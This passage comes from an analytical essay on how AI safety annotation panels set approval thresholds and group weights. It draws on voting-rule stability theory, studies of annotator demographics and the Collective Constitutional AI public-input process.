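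All three groups can accept a requirement of two approvals, since none of them would do better with one or three. They disagree about unequal weights because each group would most like to have the largest weight itself. If A had half the weight, for example, it would get one more match and B and C would each get one fewer, so B and C refuse. Even if B and C agreed, the new weights might not last. Azrieli and Kim (2016) study this problem in *On the Self-(In)Stability of Weighted Majority Rules*.

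Suppose the groups instead drew lots for the largest weight. A and C would each expect 3.67 matches and B would expect 4.67, each a third of a match less than under equal weights. All three would reject the lottery, even if they had seen the full list of outputs.

### More weight never hurts the group that gets it

A group can know that extra weight will help it without knowing anything about future outputs. Suppose a group gains some weight, the other groups lose the same amount between them, and the threshold stays the same. If the group approves an output, its gain adds at least as much to the total approving weight as the others' losses remove, so the total cannot fall. If the group objects, the approving weight comes only from the other groups, whose weights have shrunk, so the total cannot rise. Any verdict that changes therefore changes in the group's favour.

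A higher threshold blocks some outputs a group wants rejected, but also some it wants accepted. To know whether it would gain overall, the group has to predict which outputs will come up and how the others will vote.

The proof assumes that each group wants its own judgment to prevail. A group that treats other groups' votes as evidence may prefer to give those votes more weight, as defenders of competence weights recommend.

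This difference affects the six conditions that, according to Buchanan and Tullock, must all hold before a person will support a partisan rule.

| Condition | When choosing a threshold | When choosing a group weight |
|---|---|---|
| The person can predict which issues will come up | Possible with past records | Unnecessary, since extra weight cannot hurt on any issue |
| The person can predict how the best general rule would decide some of them | Possible with past records | It is enough to expect to be outvoted sometimes |
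| The person dislikes some of those decisions | True of anyone who is sometimes outvoted | True of anyone who is sometimes outvoted |
| Another rule would do better on them | A higher or lower threshold might | A larger weight for the person's own group would, if large enough |
| The gains exceed the losses on everything else | Uncertain, since the new threshold also changes other verdicts | True whenever any verdict changes, since there are no losses |
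| Everyone else agrees to the rule | Possible if the gains are spread widely | Unlikely, since the others lose |

A threshold is hard to set for partisan advantage, because the chooser's gains from it must exceed the losses. Buchanan and Tullock thought that even a "constitutional dictator", who could set the rules alone, might choose rules that suited everybody, because only a nearly omniscient person could pick the partisan rule that would benefit them over a long series of decisions. A group that could set the weights alone would not need such foresight to favor itself. Only the need for everyone's agreement would restrain it, and a developer who sets the weights without asking anyone removes that restraint.

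*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* applies its cost curves only to rules under which nobody can identify the deciding members in advance. It treats a rule that names one person as a different kind of rule, though not always a worse one. For example, putting a single commissioner in charge of road repairs would cost the average taxpayer less than letting any resident order them.

Thresholds can also have predictable losers. *Constitutional Uncertainties*, a chapter on Buchanan and Tullock's method, points out that people want a high threshold for proposals they expect to oppose and a low one for those they expect to support. A group that objects to most outputs would therefore prefer a high threshold. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues that majoritarians overlook the power of numbers and so cannot explain the inequality that persistent minorities face. If a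 group with a tenth of the weight always disagrees with everyone else, it loses at every threshold up to 0.9. An anonymous rule doesn't single this group out, but the group can still predict that it will lose.

### The exception for divided societies

Buchanan and Tullock's argument requires people to come to the constitutional stage as equals, which means that they accept their differences without rancour and that no difference gives an obvious basis for a permanent coalition. They therefore say that their analysis has "little relevance" for a society with sharp class, racial, religious or ethnic divisions, if these make coalitions predictable and one coalition starts with a clear advantage. Members of a dominant group who cared only about their economic interests would never choose to give the others an equal part in government.

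A developer that weights annotators by ethnicity or religion builds the panel around the divisions that worried Buchanan and Tullock. If the existing weights favour one group, that group is the advantaged group described in their exception and can refuse any change to the weights.

They caution against overemphasising the exception, because coalitions tend not to last where people can move between groups. By this reasoning, a panel should find it easier to agree on weights for age groups or professions than for ethnic groups, since people grow older and change jobs. A young annotator might accept extra weight for older people because they expect to have it one day. But the weights would have to stay in force for decades, which few developers can promise.

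Whether coalitions are predictable on a real panel depends on how well membership of a group predicts a person's judgments.

### How well groups predict safety judgments

In 2023, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues published *DICES Dataset*, designed to measure such differences. They selected 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers, and 123 raters in the United States each judged all of them. The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work. The remaining 104 included the same numbers of Black and White raters as the panel that judged the exchange about "the lynching tree".

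Members of some racial groups agreed with one another more than members of others did, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latine raters had the highest agreement on a standard reliability statistic, while White raters had the highest share who chose their group's most popular answer. In-house safety experts disagreed with the majority of all raters on 34% of the conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. Anyone who has seen these figures can predict that giving the experts more weight would lead to more rejections.

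Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, found only eight datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and their countries. For each dataset, they fitted a model that gives every item a typical rating and every rater a general level of strictness. On average, raters' age, gender and, where available, ethnicity explained 5.25% of the variation in strictness. Cultural zones, which group countries by their answers to the World Values Survey and by their history, explained 5.08%.

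The table shows five of the datasets. The last column is explained below.

| Dataset | Raters | Strictness explained by demographics | Strictness explained by cultural zone | Items only one cultural group would call unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 (2023), chatbot conversations | 119 | 7.4% | 7.6% | 13.1% |
| D3 (2024), offensive text | about 4,300 | 0.8% | 5.2% | 10.9% |
| CREHate (2024), toxic text | about 1,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% (not significant) | 11.1% |
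| DIVE (2025), generated images | 636 | 8.9% | 2.6% | 13.9% |
| CulturalFrames (2025), stereotypes in generated images | 379 | 4.4% (not significant) | 18.4% | not measured |

A group's preferred threshold depends on how strict its members generally are. Group membership explains little of the difference in strictness between raters, so most groups contain both strict and lenient raters and have little reason to disagree as groups about the threshold. An individual who knows that they are strict still has a reason to want a high threshold.

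The same figures are less informative about weights. Two groups could be equally strict on average but object to entirely different outputs, and this model would show no difference between them. Weights affect the verdict only on outputs that split the groups, so Saakyan and colleagues' count of such outputs is more useful here. They sorted countries into four groups by whether their people hold more traditional or more secular values, and whether they emphasize survival or self-expression more. They then counted the items that probably only one group would call unsafe, which made up roughly a tenth of most datasets.

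One comment attacked the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries found it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. With samples this small, some splits will be due to chance. When the researchers required a probability of at least 0.7 rather than 0.5, the share of such items fell to about 3%.

Countries with traditional and survival values were the only objectors on 60% of the split items in D3, 69% in DIVE and 82% in DICES-990, although DICES-990 had raters from only two of the four groups. With equal weights for all four groups and a threshold of 0.6, any three groups could pass an output, so these items would be accepted. A representative of the traditional and survival group could see from the published figures that a weight above 0.4 for the group would block every item to which the group alone objected.

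### Weights matter where groups can foresee who gains

Let d be the share of outputs that B and C approve and A rejects. At a threshold of 0.6, switching from equal weights to giving A half the total weight changes the verdict on exactly these outputs, from accept to reject. On each of them, the verdict then matches A's judgment and no longer matches B's or C's. In the running example, d is one in six.

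This makes it hard for groups to agree on weights that matter. If the groups nearly always judge alike, d is close to zero and the weights hardly change anything. If d is large enough for the weights to matter, A has that much to gain and the others have that much to lose, and they can usually see this from past ratings. A low average difference between groups doesn't solve the problem, because the weights only affect outputs on which the groups disagree.

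Individual members have less to gain than their group does. Suppose a share r of A's members hold the group's majority view on the disputed outputs. With the extra weight, those members get the judgments they want and the rest don't, so the average member gains (2r − 1)d. If the typical split were 70 to 30, as among Black raters in the exchange about "the lynching tree", the average member would gain only 0.4d. Annotators who vote on the weights as individuals may therefore be more willing to compromise than delegates who speak for the group's majority.

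Language models cannot yet reliably predict how each group will vote. Saakyan and colleagues tested four small models on this task. On D3, the only one of their three test datasets with ratings from all four cultural groups, the models did not consistently beat a baseline that labels every item unsafe. They were better at predicting which items the groups would disagree on. Not knowing how each group will vote should help people agree on a threshold, but a group can ask for more weight without knowing this.

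### Fixing the weights before the outputs are drawn

Developers could ask the groups to choose weights before anyone has selected the outputs. Like setting a threshold in advance, this makes it harder to adjust the rule so that a particular answer or model passes.

But choosing early does not remove A's reason to want more weight, since extra weight can't make A lose a match, whichever outputs are selected. To restore the veil, A would have to be unsure which group it would be. A developer can create that uncertainty by assigning roles at random, for example by letting chance determine which of several similar panels will have the final say, but not when the groups are men and women, or Indians and Americans.

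### Replacing names with a formula

Groups might find it easier to agree on a formula for weights that doesn't name any group. *On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson, 2006) derives one for countries that each send a single delegate to a common council. To maximise the expected total satisfaction of all citizens, each country's weight should be the expected surplus of citizens who agree with its delegate's vote over those who disagree. If 62% of a country favours a proposal and 38% opposes it, the surplus is 24% of the population.

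Under this formula, a group's weight depends on its cohesion as well as its size. A group of 10 that usually splits 9 to 1 has a surplus of 8, so it gets twice the weight of a group of 20 that usually splits 12 to 8, which has a surplus of 4. In Barberà and Jackson's example, three countries have one, one and three citizens, whose preferences are independent. Weights proportional to population would let the largest country decide everything, although its delegate often speaks for only two of its three citizens. The best weights are 1, 1 and 1.5, which have the same effect as giving each country one vote and raise total expected satisfaction from 1.5 to 1.75.

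The threshold is calculated separately from the weights. Its formula is still λ/(1 + λ), which doesn't depend on any country's size, so people could agree on the threshold while still disagreeing about the weights. This separation holds only if the objection ratio λ is the same in every country and preferences in one country are independent of those in another.

Every country knows its own population, so it can tell whether the formula benefits it. Barberà and Jackson compare two sets of weights for the European Union's Council of Ministers. If larger countries contain more independent blocs of opinion, such as farmers or union members, their internal disagreements partly cancel out, and the best weight grows roughly with the square root of population. The weights in the Nice Treaty of 2000 fit this model closely. If every country has the same number of blocs, the best weights are proportional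 to population, like those proposed in a 2003 draft constitution.

With blocs of one million people, Germany would count 7.3 times as much as a country of one million under the first model and 83 times as much under the second. Germany does not appear in either formula, but any German delegate could see which was better for Germany. Barberà and Jackson regard the choice between the models as an empirical question about how opinions are distributed. Good data could settle it, but only among people who already accept the aim of maximising total satisfaction.

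Small groups have a reason to reject that aim. Suppose two countries have one bloc each and a third has five. Under the formula, any two countries can outvote the other. If the third country grows to seven blocs, its weight rises to 2.19, more than the other two combined, so it decides alone. In Barberà and Jackson's calculation, the expected satisfaction of people in the small countries falls from 0.25 to 0.

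Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes, meaning how much the decision affects their interests. Strong feelings alone do not give someone a stake. The principle also settles who belongs on a panel, since everyone with a stake, and no one else, should have some power. A person who might be the victim of a weapon that a chatbot helped to build would then have a claim to be represented, even if they had never used a chatbot.

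Stakes vary from one comparison to another, so the weights must vary too. In the earlier dispute over a medical question, the policies formed a cycle, each losing to another by two groups to one. Suppose the policies would serve the groups' interests as follows:

| Group | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 9 |

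Each group's weight in a comparison is the difference between its two scores. Refusal beats a partial answer because C's weight of 4 exceeds A's and B's combined weight of 2. A partial answer beats a full one by 4 to 3, and refusal beats a full answer by 5 to 2. The cycle has disappeared, and the ranking matches the order of the total scores. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that this always happens if people vote according to their interests. Their version of the theorem can also give priority to people who are badly off.

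Stakes may restore some of the uncertainty that population removes, because different groups have the most at stake on different topics. Suppose A, B and C each care most about one of three equally common topics, and each gets half the weight on its own topic. On its topic, A prevents a share d of unwanted acceptances, each of which would do it λ units of harm. On each of the other two topics, it loses a share d of outputs it wanted, each worth 1 unit to it. A therefore gains overall if λ is above 2. If the same holds for B and C, all three could agree to these weights even with full knowledge of the outputs. If A had the most at stake on every topic, B and C would have no selfish reason to agree.

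Critics also doubt that unequal votes are compatible with equal standing. If one person's vote counts for two and another's for one, the first seems to have power over the second. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* attributes this view to the philosophers Niko Kolodny and Elizabeth Anderson, but defends unequal weights where people's stakes differ. Those who support weighting votes by stakes also disagree about how to do it. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's method faces serious objections and propose one based on personal autonomy instead.

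Measuring stakes reopens the conflict of values more directly. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say it requires a general theory of justice, because people must first decide which interests count and how to compare them. Believers might say the comment about the Catholic Church damages their standing in society, which would be an interest, while others might say believers merely feel strongly about it. A panel that disagrees about whether the comment is acceptable will probably also disagree about whether believers have an interest at stake.

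### Who draws the groups

Every formula for group weights depends on how the groups are divided. Suppose each group automatically gets an equal weight. If A persuades the developer to count its younger and older members as separate groups, there are four groups with a weight of 0.25 each. A's two halves together hold half the weight, and as long as they vote alike, every verdict is the same as when A openly had a weight of 0.5. B and C would have rejected that weight if A had asked for it directly.

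Weights proportional to population prevent this particular trick, because each half of A would get half of A's weight. Square-root weights don't prevent it, because a group of four million people would have a weight of 2, but two groups of two million would have 1.41 each, or 2.83 together.

How a developer divides annotators into groups can change the verdict, even when all groups have the same size and weight. Suppose five of nine annotators approve an output, and the developer divides the nine into three groups of three that each decide by majority. The output passes if the share of groups that approve is at least 0.6. If the groups contain three, two and no supporters, two groups approve and the output passes. If they contain three, one and one, only one group approves and the output fails.

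The best formula for weighting groups may depend on how the groups are divided. According to *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (2017), fair weights depend on how much people differ within constituencies compared with how much constituencies differ from one another. Dividing annotators by age instead of country changes both quantities, so nobody can choose the right formula before choosing the groups.

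Current data do not consistently support one division. In DIVE, demographic groups explained more than three times as much of the variation in strictness as cultural zones did, but in CulturalFrames, cultural zones explained about four times as much as demographic groups. Researchers also choose categories partly for convenience. Aroyo and colleagues limited the number of groups to simplify recruitment and analysis, and expected finer divisions to reveal further differences. Saakyan and colleagues warn that their four cultural groups can combine countries that differ substantially. These choices are reasonable in a study, but if a developer used the same categories to assign weights, the categories would determine which minorities counted as separate groups.

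A developer can avoid drawing group boundaries by counting annotators individually. Barberà and Jackson find that treating everybody as one district, which amounts to direct democracy, gives the highest total satisfaction. But a panel is a sample of the people its decisions affect, so the developer must still decide whom to recruit. If it hires 60 raters from one country and five from another, it has implicitly weighted the two countries twelve to one.

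## Whether an agreed threshold or weighting would last

Groups that agree on a threshold and weights may reopen the question later, for example whenever the developer releases a new model. Barbera and Jackson call a rule self-stable if no alternative would get enough votes under that rule to replace it. If a panel of ten annotators requires seven approvals, that threshold is self-stable unless at least seven of them prefer the same alternative.

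In their model, people vote on the threshold before they know what they will think of the next output, but they know how likely each person is to approve it. A developer could get these probabilities from its records. Each annotator prefers the threshold that will most often produce the verdict they want.

### Which threshold each annotator wants

An annotator can find their preferred threshold by imagining that exactly k people approve an output and asking whether they are more likely to be among the supporters or the objectors. If they are more likely to be a supporter, they want k approvals to be enough. Their preferred threshold is the smallest such k.

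Suppose all n annotators are equally likely to approve an output. If k of them approve, each has a k/n chance of being one of the supporters, so everyone wants the output to pass when more than half approve. Simple majority is then the only self-stable rule for a panel with an odd number of members. This holds even if each annotator approves only 1% of outputs, because the result depends on how likely annotators are to approve compared with one another.

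The result assumes that an unwanted acceptance is as bad as an unwanted rejection. If all ten members of a uniform panel instead think an unwanted acceptance is three times as bad, the same reasoning leads them all to prefer requiring eight approvals, and eight becomes the only self-stable threshold. A strict safety threshold can therefore last if people agree on how much worse an unwanted acceptance is and approve outputs at similar rates.

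Panels with two groups of annotators are less predictable. In one of Barbera and Jackson's examples, six voters have a 99% chance of favouring a proposal and four have a 1% chance, which here would correspond to lenient and strict annotators. If exactly three people approve an output, they are almost certainly all lenient, and a lenient annotator has slightly less than an even chance of being one of them. If exactly four approve, that chance is nearly two in three. The lenient annotators therefore prefer a threshold of four, while the strict ones prefer eight.

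The table shows how often each camp would get the verdict it wants.

| Approvals needed | Lenient annotators | Strict annotators | What happens in a vote on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.00% | 1.00% | the four strict annotators raise it to 8 |
| 5 | 98.95% | 1.14% | the six lenient annotators lower it to 4 |
| 6 | 95.30% | 6.62% | the six lenient annotators lower it to 4 |
| 7 | 4.71% | 97.17% | neither camp has seven votes |
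| 8 | 1.06% | 99.00% | neither camp has eight votes |

Only thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable. If the panel starts with a simple majority of six, the lenient annotators can lower the threshold to four and gain about four percentage points. But four votes are now enough to change the rule, so the strict annotators raise the threshold to eight. The lenient annotators can't reverse this, and from then on they get their way about 1% of the time.

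### A panel that never settles

Some panels have no self-stable threshold. In Barbera and Jackson's example, three of five voters approve half of all proposals, the fourth approves 3/8 and the fifth 3/16. Their preferred thresholds are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4. If the threshold is three, the first three voters lower it to two. Two votes are then enough for the fourth and fifth voters to raise it to three again. The other thresholds are not stable either. Four voters would lower a threshold of four, and all five would vote to change a threshold of one or five.

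The cycle depends on a very small advantage. When the threshold moves from three to two, each of the first three voters gets the verdict they want on one more output in 512. The fourth voter loses the verdict they want on about 11% of outputs, and the fifth on about 25%. If calling a vote took any effort, or if the first three cared a little about the others, the threshold would probably stay at three.

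A panel can also prevent such cycles by ruling out thresholds below a simple majority. Barbera and Jackson prove that a self-stable threshold then always exists. People who wanted a lower threshold now favour simple majority, and the median of everyone's preferred thresholds is self-stable. On the panel of five, that is three approvals.

### A separate rule for amendments

A panel might require more votes to change its threshold than to accept an output. The panel of ten could keep accepting outputs with six approvals but require seven votes to change that threshold. Neither the six lenient annotators nor the four strict ones could then change it on their own.

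A supermajority requirement is fragile if a simple majority can change it. California used to require two-thirds of voters to approve school bonds, but in 2000 a 53.4% majority lowered the requirement to 55%.

A stricter amendment rule helps only if no camp is large enough to meet it alone. Suppose a panel has 11 lenient and 5 strict annotators, with the same probabilities as before, and accepts outputs by simple majority but needs a two-thirds vote to amend its rules. The 11 lenient annotators make up more than two-thirds of the 16 members, so they can lower the threshold by themselves.

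A rule that uses simple majority for outputs and unanimity for amendments is always self-stable in the model. Since simple majority gives the highest total satisfaction, any other threshold that makes someone better off must make someone else worse off, and that person will block the change. Barbera and Jackson also find that the median of people's preferred thresholds is always stable if amendments need at least a majority. But the median differs from panel to panel, and a new AI model may shift it.

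Buchanan and Tullock's scheme has a similar form, but they require unanimity because they think it makes the rule legitimate. In Barbera and Jackson's model, the unanimity requirement only blocks changes, so it would protect majority rule just as well if a developer had imposed that rule without asking anyone. Barbera and Jackson say they are not trying to show which constitutions are better.

Requiring unanimity for changes does not protect every threshold a contractarian might choose. Suppose a uniform panel of ten sets its threshold at seven approvals because of cost, but its members later care only about how often they get their way and consider both kinds of error equally bad. All ten will then prefer a threshold of six and agree to the change.

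### How weights hold up

The same test applies to group weights. A rival rule wins if the groups that prefer it have enough weight under the existing rule. For groups A, B and C, the table shows what would happen if someone proposed equal weights with a threshold of 0.6. The groups expect future outputs to resemble the six they have already judged.

| Existing rule | Verdicts that match A, B and C | Who gains from equal weights | Would they win? |
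|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 3, 4, 3 | A, B and C | Yes, they have all the weight |
| A has half the weight, threshold 0.5 | 5, 4, 3 | B and C | Yes, their 0.5 meets the threshold |
| A has half the weight, threshold 0.6 | 5, 4, 3 | B and C | No, their 0.5 falls short |

A has the same advantage in the last two rows but keeps it only in the final row, where A can veto outputs and therefore amendments.

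Once the three groups have equal weights, no other rule can win the support of two of them. Any two groups already get their way when they agree, so a new rule could change only the verdicts on which they disagree, and any change that helped one would hurt the other.

This protection disappears on larger panels. Suppose five groups have equal weights, decide by simple majority, and judge independently, each approving half of all outputs. Each group gets the verdict it wants 68.75% of the time. Three groups can vote to divide all the weight among themselves, after which each of them gets the verdict it wants 75% of the time and each of the other two 50%. The new arrangement is stable because it is equivalent to the three-group panel, since the other two groups have no weight.

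Azrieli and Kim extended self-stability to weighted majority rules in 2016 and found that only a few rules of a very particular form satisfy it. They suggest this could explain why societies tend to use more conservative rules for changing their voting rules than for ordinary decisions.

Gafni (2025) goes further in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, showing that under narrow assumptions the only stable rule is a dictatorship, in which one voter decides everything. The result assumes that voters judge independently and are as likely to approve as to object. They may consider any rule that follows unanimous votes and under which an extra approval never turns an acceptance into a rejection. A rule counts as stable only if it survives whichever way indifferent voters vote.

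Whether a rule lasts depends heavily on how indifferent groups vote. Suppose A, B and C have equal weights, and someone proposes accepting every output that A or B approves. This changes the verdict on outputs that only A approves and on outputs that only B approves. If these are equally common, A and B each gain as much as they lose, so they are indifferent, while C loses in both cases. The proposal passes if A and B vote yes, but fails if indifferent groups vote to keep the existing rule. Even if indifferent groups vote for change, dictatorship is not the only rule that survives when people may consider only weighted majority rules. Gafni shows that a rule also survives if it gives one voter a veto and lets that voter pass a proposal with any one partner. A has this position with half the weight and a threshold of 0.6.

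Gafni's second result assumes that indifferent voters keep the existing rule, but requires the rule to survive under any expectation about future decisions that all voters share. A weighted majority rule survives exactly when every minimal winning coalition has at most two members. A minimal winning coalition is a set of voters who can pass an output together, but not if any one of them drops out. The surviving rules are dictatorship, a majority vote among three voters that ignores everyone else, and rules under which one voter has a veto and needs the support of at least one voter from a fixed list. Gafni notes that Azrieli and Kim reached the same class of rules from different assumptions.

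A panel of ten that requires seven approvals fails this test. If seven of the annotators expect many outputs to get only six approvals, all from within this group, all seven may gain by lowering the threshold to six, and they have enough votes to do it.

The test is demanding, since a rule fails if people would replace it under even one shared expectation. Gafni also proves that every weighted majority rule survives under at least one shared expectation, so his results don't predict that a particular panel will end up with a dictator. They do show that few rules survive under every shared expectation, which is a concern if expectations change with each new model.

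A panel could also refuse to consider unequal weights. When Gafni allows only anonymous rules, which treat all voters alike, simple majority plays much of the role that dictatorship plays in his other results. Dropping stricter requirements then leads towards equal voting rather than concentrated power.

### When groups care about power itself

*Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025) assumes that voters care only about how much power a rule gives them, which they can calculate without predicting any outputs. It also assumes that a set of voters with enough votes will replace a rule if at least one of them gains and none loses, which makes change easier. Those who gain could compensate those who are indifferent, for example by supporting them on another matter.

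Under these assumptions, every stable rule gives at least one voter a veto. Unanimity is stable, although A, B and C were all willing to abandon it in the earlier example so that more verdicts would match their judgments. If they cared only about power, they would have no reason to switch to equal weights with a threshold of 0.6, because each has a third of the power under either rule.

*Minimal Stable Voting Rules* also lets people use the amendment rule to change the amendment rule itself, as many national constitutions do. Majority rule is then unstable if amendments need two-thirds, but stable if they need unanimity, as it is in Barbera and Jackson's model.

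### Voters who look further ahead

In the cases so far, people have considered only the next change. The lenient annotators on the panel of ten lowered the threshold to four without foreseeing that the strict ones would raise it to eight. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) studies people who do foresee such consequences. Those who gain power from a reform cannot promise not to use that power for further changes. An arrangement is stable only if no group with enough votes to replace it prefers another stable arrangement.

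By this test, the lenient annotators should lower the threshold from six to five and stop. A threshold of five gives them almost everything that four would, and the strict annotators, who have only four votes, cannot change it. The panel would then have three stable thresholds: five, seven and eight. The lenient annotators would have to give up the further gain of 0.05 percentage points from moving to four, which should be easy once they understand what that move would lead to.

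Gafni applied a similar test to every weighted majority rule for small groups whose members judge independently and approve half the time. With four voters, 30 of the 80 rules are stable even if the voters don't look ahead, and ten more are stable if they do. With five voters, 80 of the 1,683 rules are stable without foresight, and 86 more are stable with it.

One of the additional rules for five voters gives one voter two votes and the others one each, and requires four of the six votes. The voter with two votes gets the desired verdict 81.25% of the time and the others 62.5%, for an average of 66.25%, compared with 65% when three voters share all the power. Simple majority among all five would average 68.75%, but it would not last even if voters looked ahead, because three of them could take over knowing that the other two couldn't remove them.

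### Unanimous amendments with unequal weights

Larger panels can still protect their weights by requiring unanimity for amendments. Gafni proves that this requirement makes a weighted majority rule stable under every shared expectation, as long as the rule has no bias towards the default. A rule has no such bias if reversing every vote on an output always reverses the result. Simple majority on a panel with an odd number of members meets this condition, and so do many rules with unequal weights.

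Strict thresholds are less secure. Suppose ten annotators form blocs of three, three and four, and expect every output to please exactly two of the blocs, with each pair equally common. If an output needs eight approvals, nothing passes, so each annotator gets the verdict they want only on the third of outputs they dislike. With a threshold of six, every output would pass and each annotator would get the verdict they want on two-thirds of them, so all ten agree to relax the threshold. Gafni proves more generally that no amendment rule of the kind he studies can protect a threshold this strict under every expectation the annotators might share about the outputs.

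This matters for safety thresholds, but it again assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. The ten annotators would gain from the looser rule only if their objection ratio, λ, is below 2. If they consider an unwanted acceptance three times as bad as an unwanted rejection, they will keep the requirement of eight.

### When the developer can override the rule

These protections assume that the written amendment rule is the one people follow. If a developer can change the settings by itself, only its approval matters in practice, and a threshold lasts only as long as the developer prefers it to the alternatives. Requiring all groups to consent may still make a change embarrassing, but it doesn't prevent the change.

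Unanimity requirements have failed in this way before. Gafni mentions the Articles of Confederation, which required every state to agree to an amendment. In the 1780s the American states replaced the Articles with the Constitution, which took effect once nine of the 13 had ratified it.

A developer may be able to get around the amendment rule without breaking it. Gafni doubts the value of separate amendment rules because ordinary decisions cover budgets, appointments and emergencies. Unless the system is carefully designed, whoever controls these decisions can turn the amendment rule into a "dead letter". In a legislature, the voting majority usually controls them, but on an AI panel the developer usually does, because annotators only accept or reject outputs.

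Suppose the panel requires seven approvals out of ten, and nobody can change that number without unanimous consent. An output gets five approvals and fails. The developer replaces two of the five objectors with people who are likely to approve such outputs, and the next similar output passes with seven. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold to five for these outputs, although the written threshold is still seven. The developer could also send fewer outputs to the panel or declare an urgent release exempt.

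Something similar seems to happen in decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which run on blockchains and usually let people vote in proportion to the tokens they hold. Gafni cites a finding by Kitzler and colleagues that voting power had shifted shortly before the decision on more than 14% of motions. Even when software enforces a DAO's voting rule exactly, people can change the result by changing who holds the tokens.

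A panel that wants its agreement to last would therefore have to apply the amendment rule to recruitment, the definition of groups and exemptions from review as well. It could also let a separate body decide on amendments. Optimism, one of the DAOs Gafni describes, has a house of token holders for regular proposals and a citizens' house for changes to its governance. A separate body helps only if the developer cannot appoint or dismiss its members at will.

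### How well the models fit annotators

If a new model produces very different outputs, a developer cannot reliably predict from its records how often each annotator will approve them. If all annotators find the new outputs better, or all find them worse, a uniform panel has no reason to change its threshold. But if the outputs improve for some annotators and not for others, a uniform panel may split into groups like the lenient and strict ones, and its threshold may no longer be stable.

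Barbera and Jackson assume that people's judgments are independent, and they warn that some forms of correlation could undermine their analysis. Gafni allows any correlation but assumes everyone has the same expectations. If two groups expect different things of the next model, they might support a change that the theorems imply they would block, or block one that the theorems imply they would support.

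Annotators may also know more than the theoretical model assumes. For example, an annotator may have already judged the new model's first outputs but not seen the other votes. Jeong and Kim (2017) work out which decision rules are self-stable at this intermediate stage when the weights are fixed.

The models leave out how proposals are chosen, but a developer may be the only party that can propose a new threshold. On the panel of ten, the developer could propose lowering the threshold from six to four, let the lenient annotators approve the change, and never put the strict annotators' proposal for eight to a vote. The threshold would then stay at four, even though four is not self-stable.

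The voters in these models also want to win every decision, but conscientious annotators may care more about whether the verdict is right. In an extension, Gafni considers a ruling committee whose members value both accurate decisions and their own share of the spoils. If they care only about accuracy, and each is right more often than not, nobody gains by excluding others, and the only stable committee includes everyone or, if the total is even, all but one. If they care only about the spoils, power ends up with one or two people. Between these extremes, the large stable committees shrink as each member becomes more accurate, because a small committee then decides nearly as well as a large one. Gafni suggests that AI that improves people's judgment could therefore make a much smaller elite stable.

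Paid annotators might not care about the verdicts or their own influence. They could accept whatever settings the developer proposes, and a threshold might then last for years because nobody on the panel has a reason to contest it.

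## Who sets the parameters now, and what each claim to set them rests on

If annotators rarely contest a threshold, whoever first set it has lasting influence. Researchers and companies have asked members of the public how AI models should behave, but in the best-documented projects the researchers chose the panel, the groups, the weights and the cutoff themselves.

### How a public vote became a constitution

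Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran what they believe was the first project to train a language model on principles collected from the public. They asked 1,002 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). Participants used the online platform Polis to vote on short statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and submitted 1,127 statements of their own. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and demands that training could not meet, which left 275.

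Polis places participants who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map, and an algorithm then divides them into groups. Here it found two groups, with 708 and 386 members. These add up to more than the 1,002 participants reported, so the sizes are approximate.

The researchers ranked the statements by their group-aware consensus, which is the product of the groups' estimated approval rates:

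GAC(s) = P(agree with s | group A) × P(agree with s | group B).

If 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller group agree with a statement, it scores 0.45. A second statement with 70% agreement in each group scores 0.49 and ranks higher, although about 76% of all participants support the first and only 70% support the second. The groups count equally whatever their size, so each person in the smaller group counts for more. When both groups approve at the same rate, an extra vote in the smaller group raises the score about 1.8 times as much as one in the larger group.

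The public statements' scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, and the researchers set the cutoff at 0.723. They counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution that Anthropic already used for its Claude models, then took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 ideas too. They wanted the new constitution to resemble the old one so that their training method would work on it and the two resulting models would be comparable. They acknowledge that the threshold had no "true" reference point.

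This technical choice made the rule strict. No approval rate can exceed 1, so a statement failed unless at least 72.3% of each group agreed with it. If everyone had voted on every statement, about 107 members of the smaller group, roughly a tenth of all participants, could have blocked a statement by disagreeing or passing. If both groups approved at the same rate, that rate had to be at least about 85%. A threshold of 0.85 corresponds to an objection ratio of 5.7, which nobody derived from how much harm a bad principle might do.

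The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement that 90% of each group supports scores 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four, so with four groups it would miss the same cutoff.

Participants wrote statements and voted on them, but no step that Huang and colleagues describe let them vote on the groups, the formula or the cutoff. The researchers also decided who could take part, screening out people who had never come across generative AI. They could not balance the sample by race because the survey company did not offer that option. They disclose these choices, and they published the votes and code so others could try different settings.

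One advantage of opinion groups over groups based on age or ethnicity is that they form only after people have voted, so nobody can ask beforehand for extra weight for their own group. This restores some of the veil of uncertainty, although people with unusual views can guess that they will end up in a minority.

### Public aims and expert rules

*Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) relied on the public to judge which outcomes were desirable and on experts to judge how to achieve them. About 600 members of the American public helped to set objectives for how a chatbot should handle mental health questions, such as outcomes it should bring about or avoid. Seven mental health experts refined these objectives and developed rules of behaviour that they expected to achieve them.

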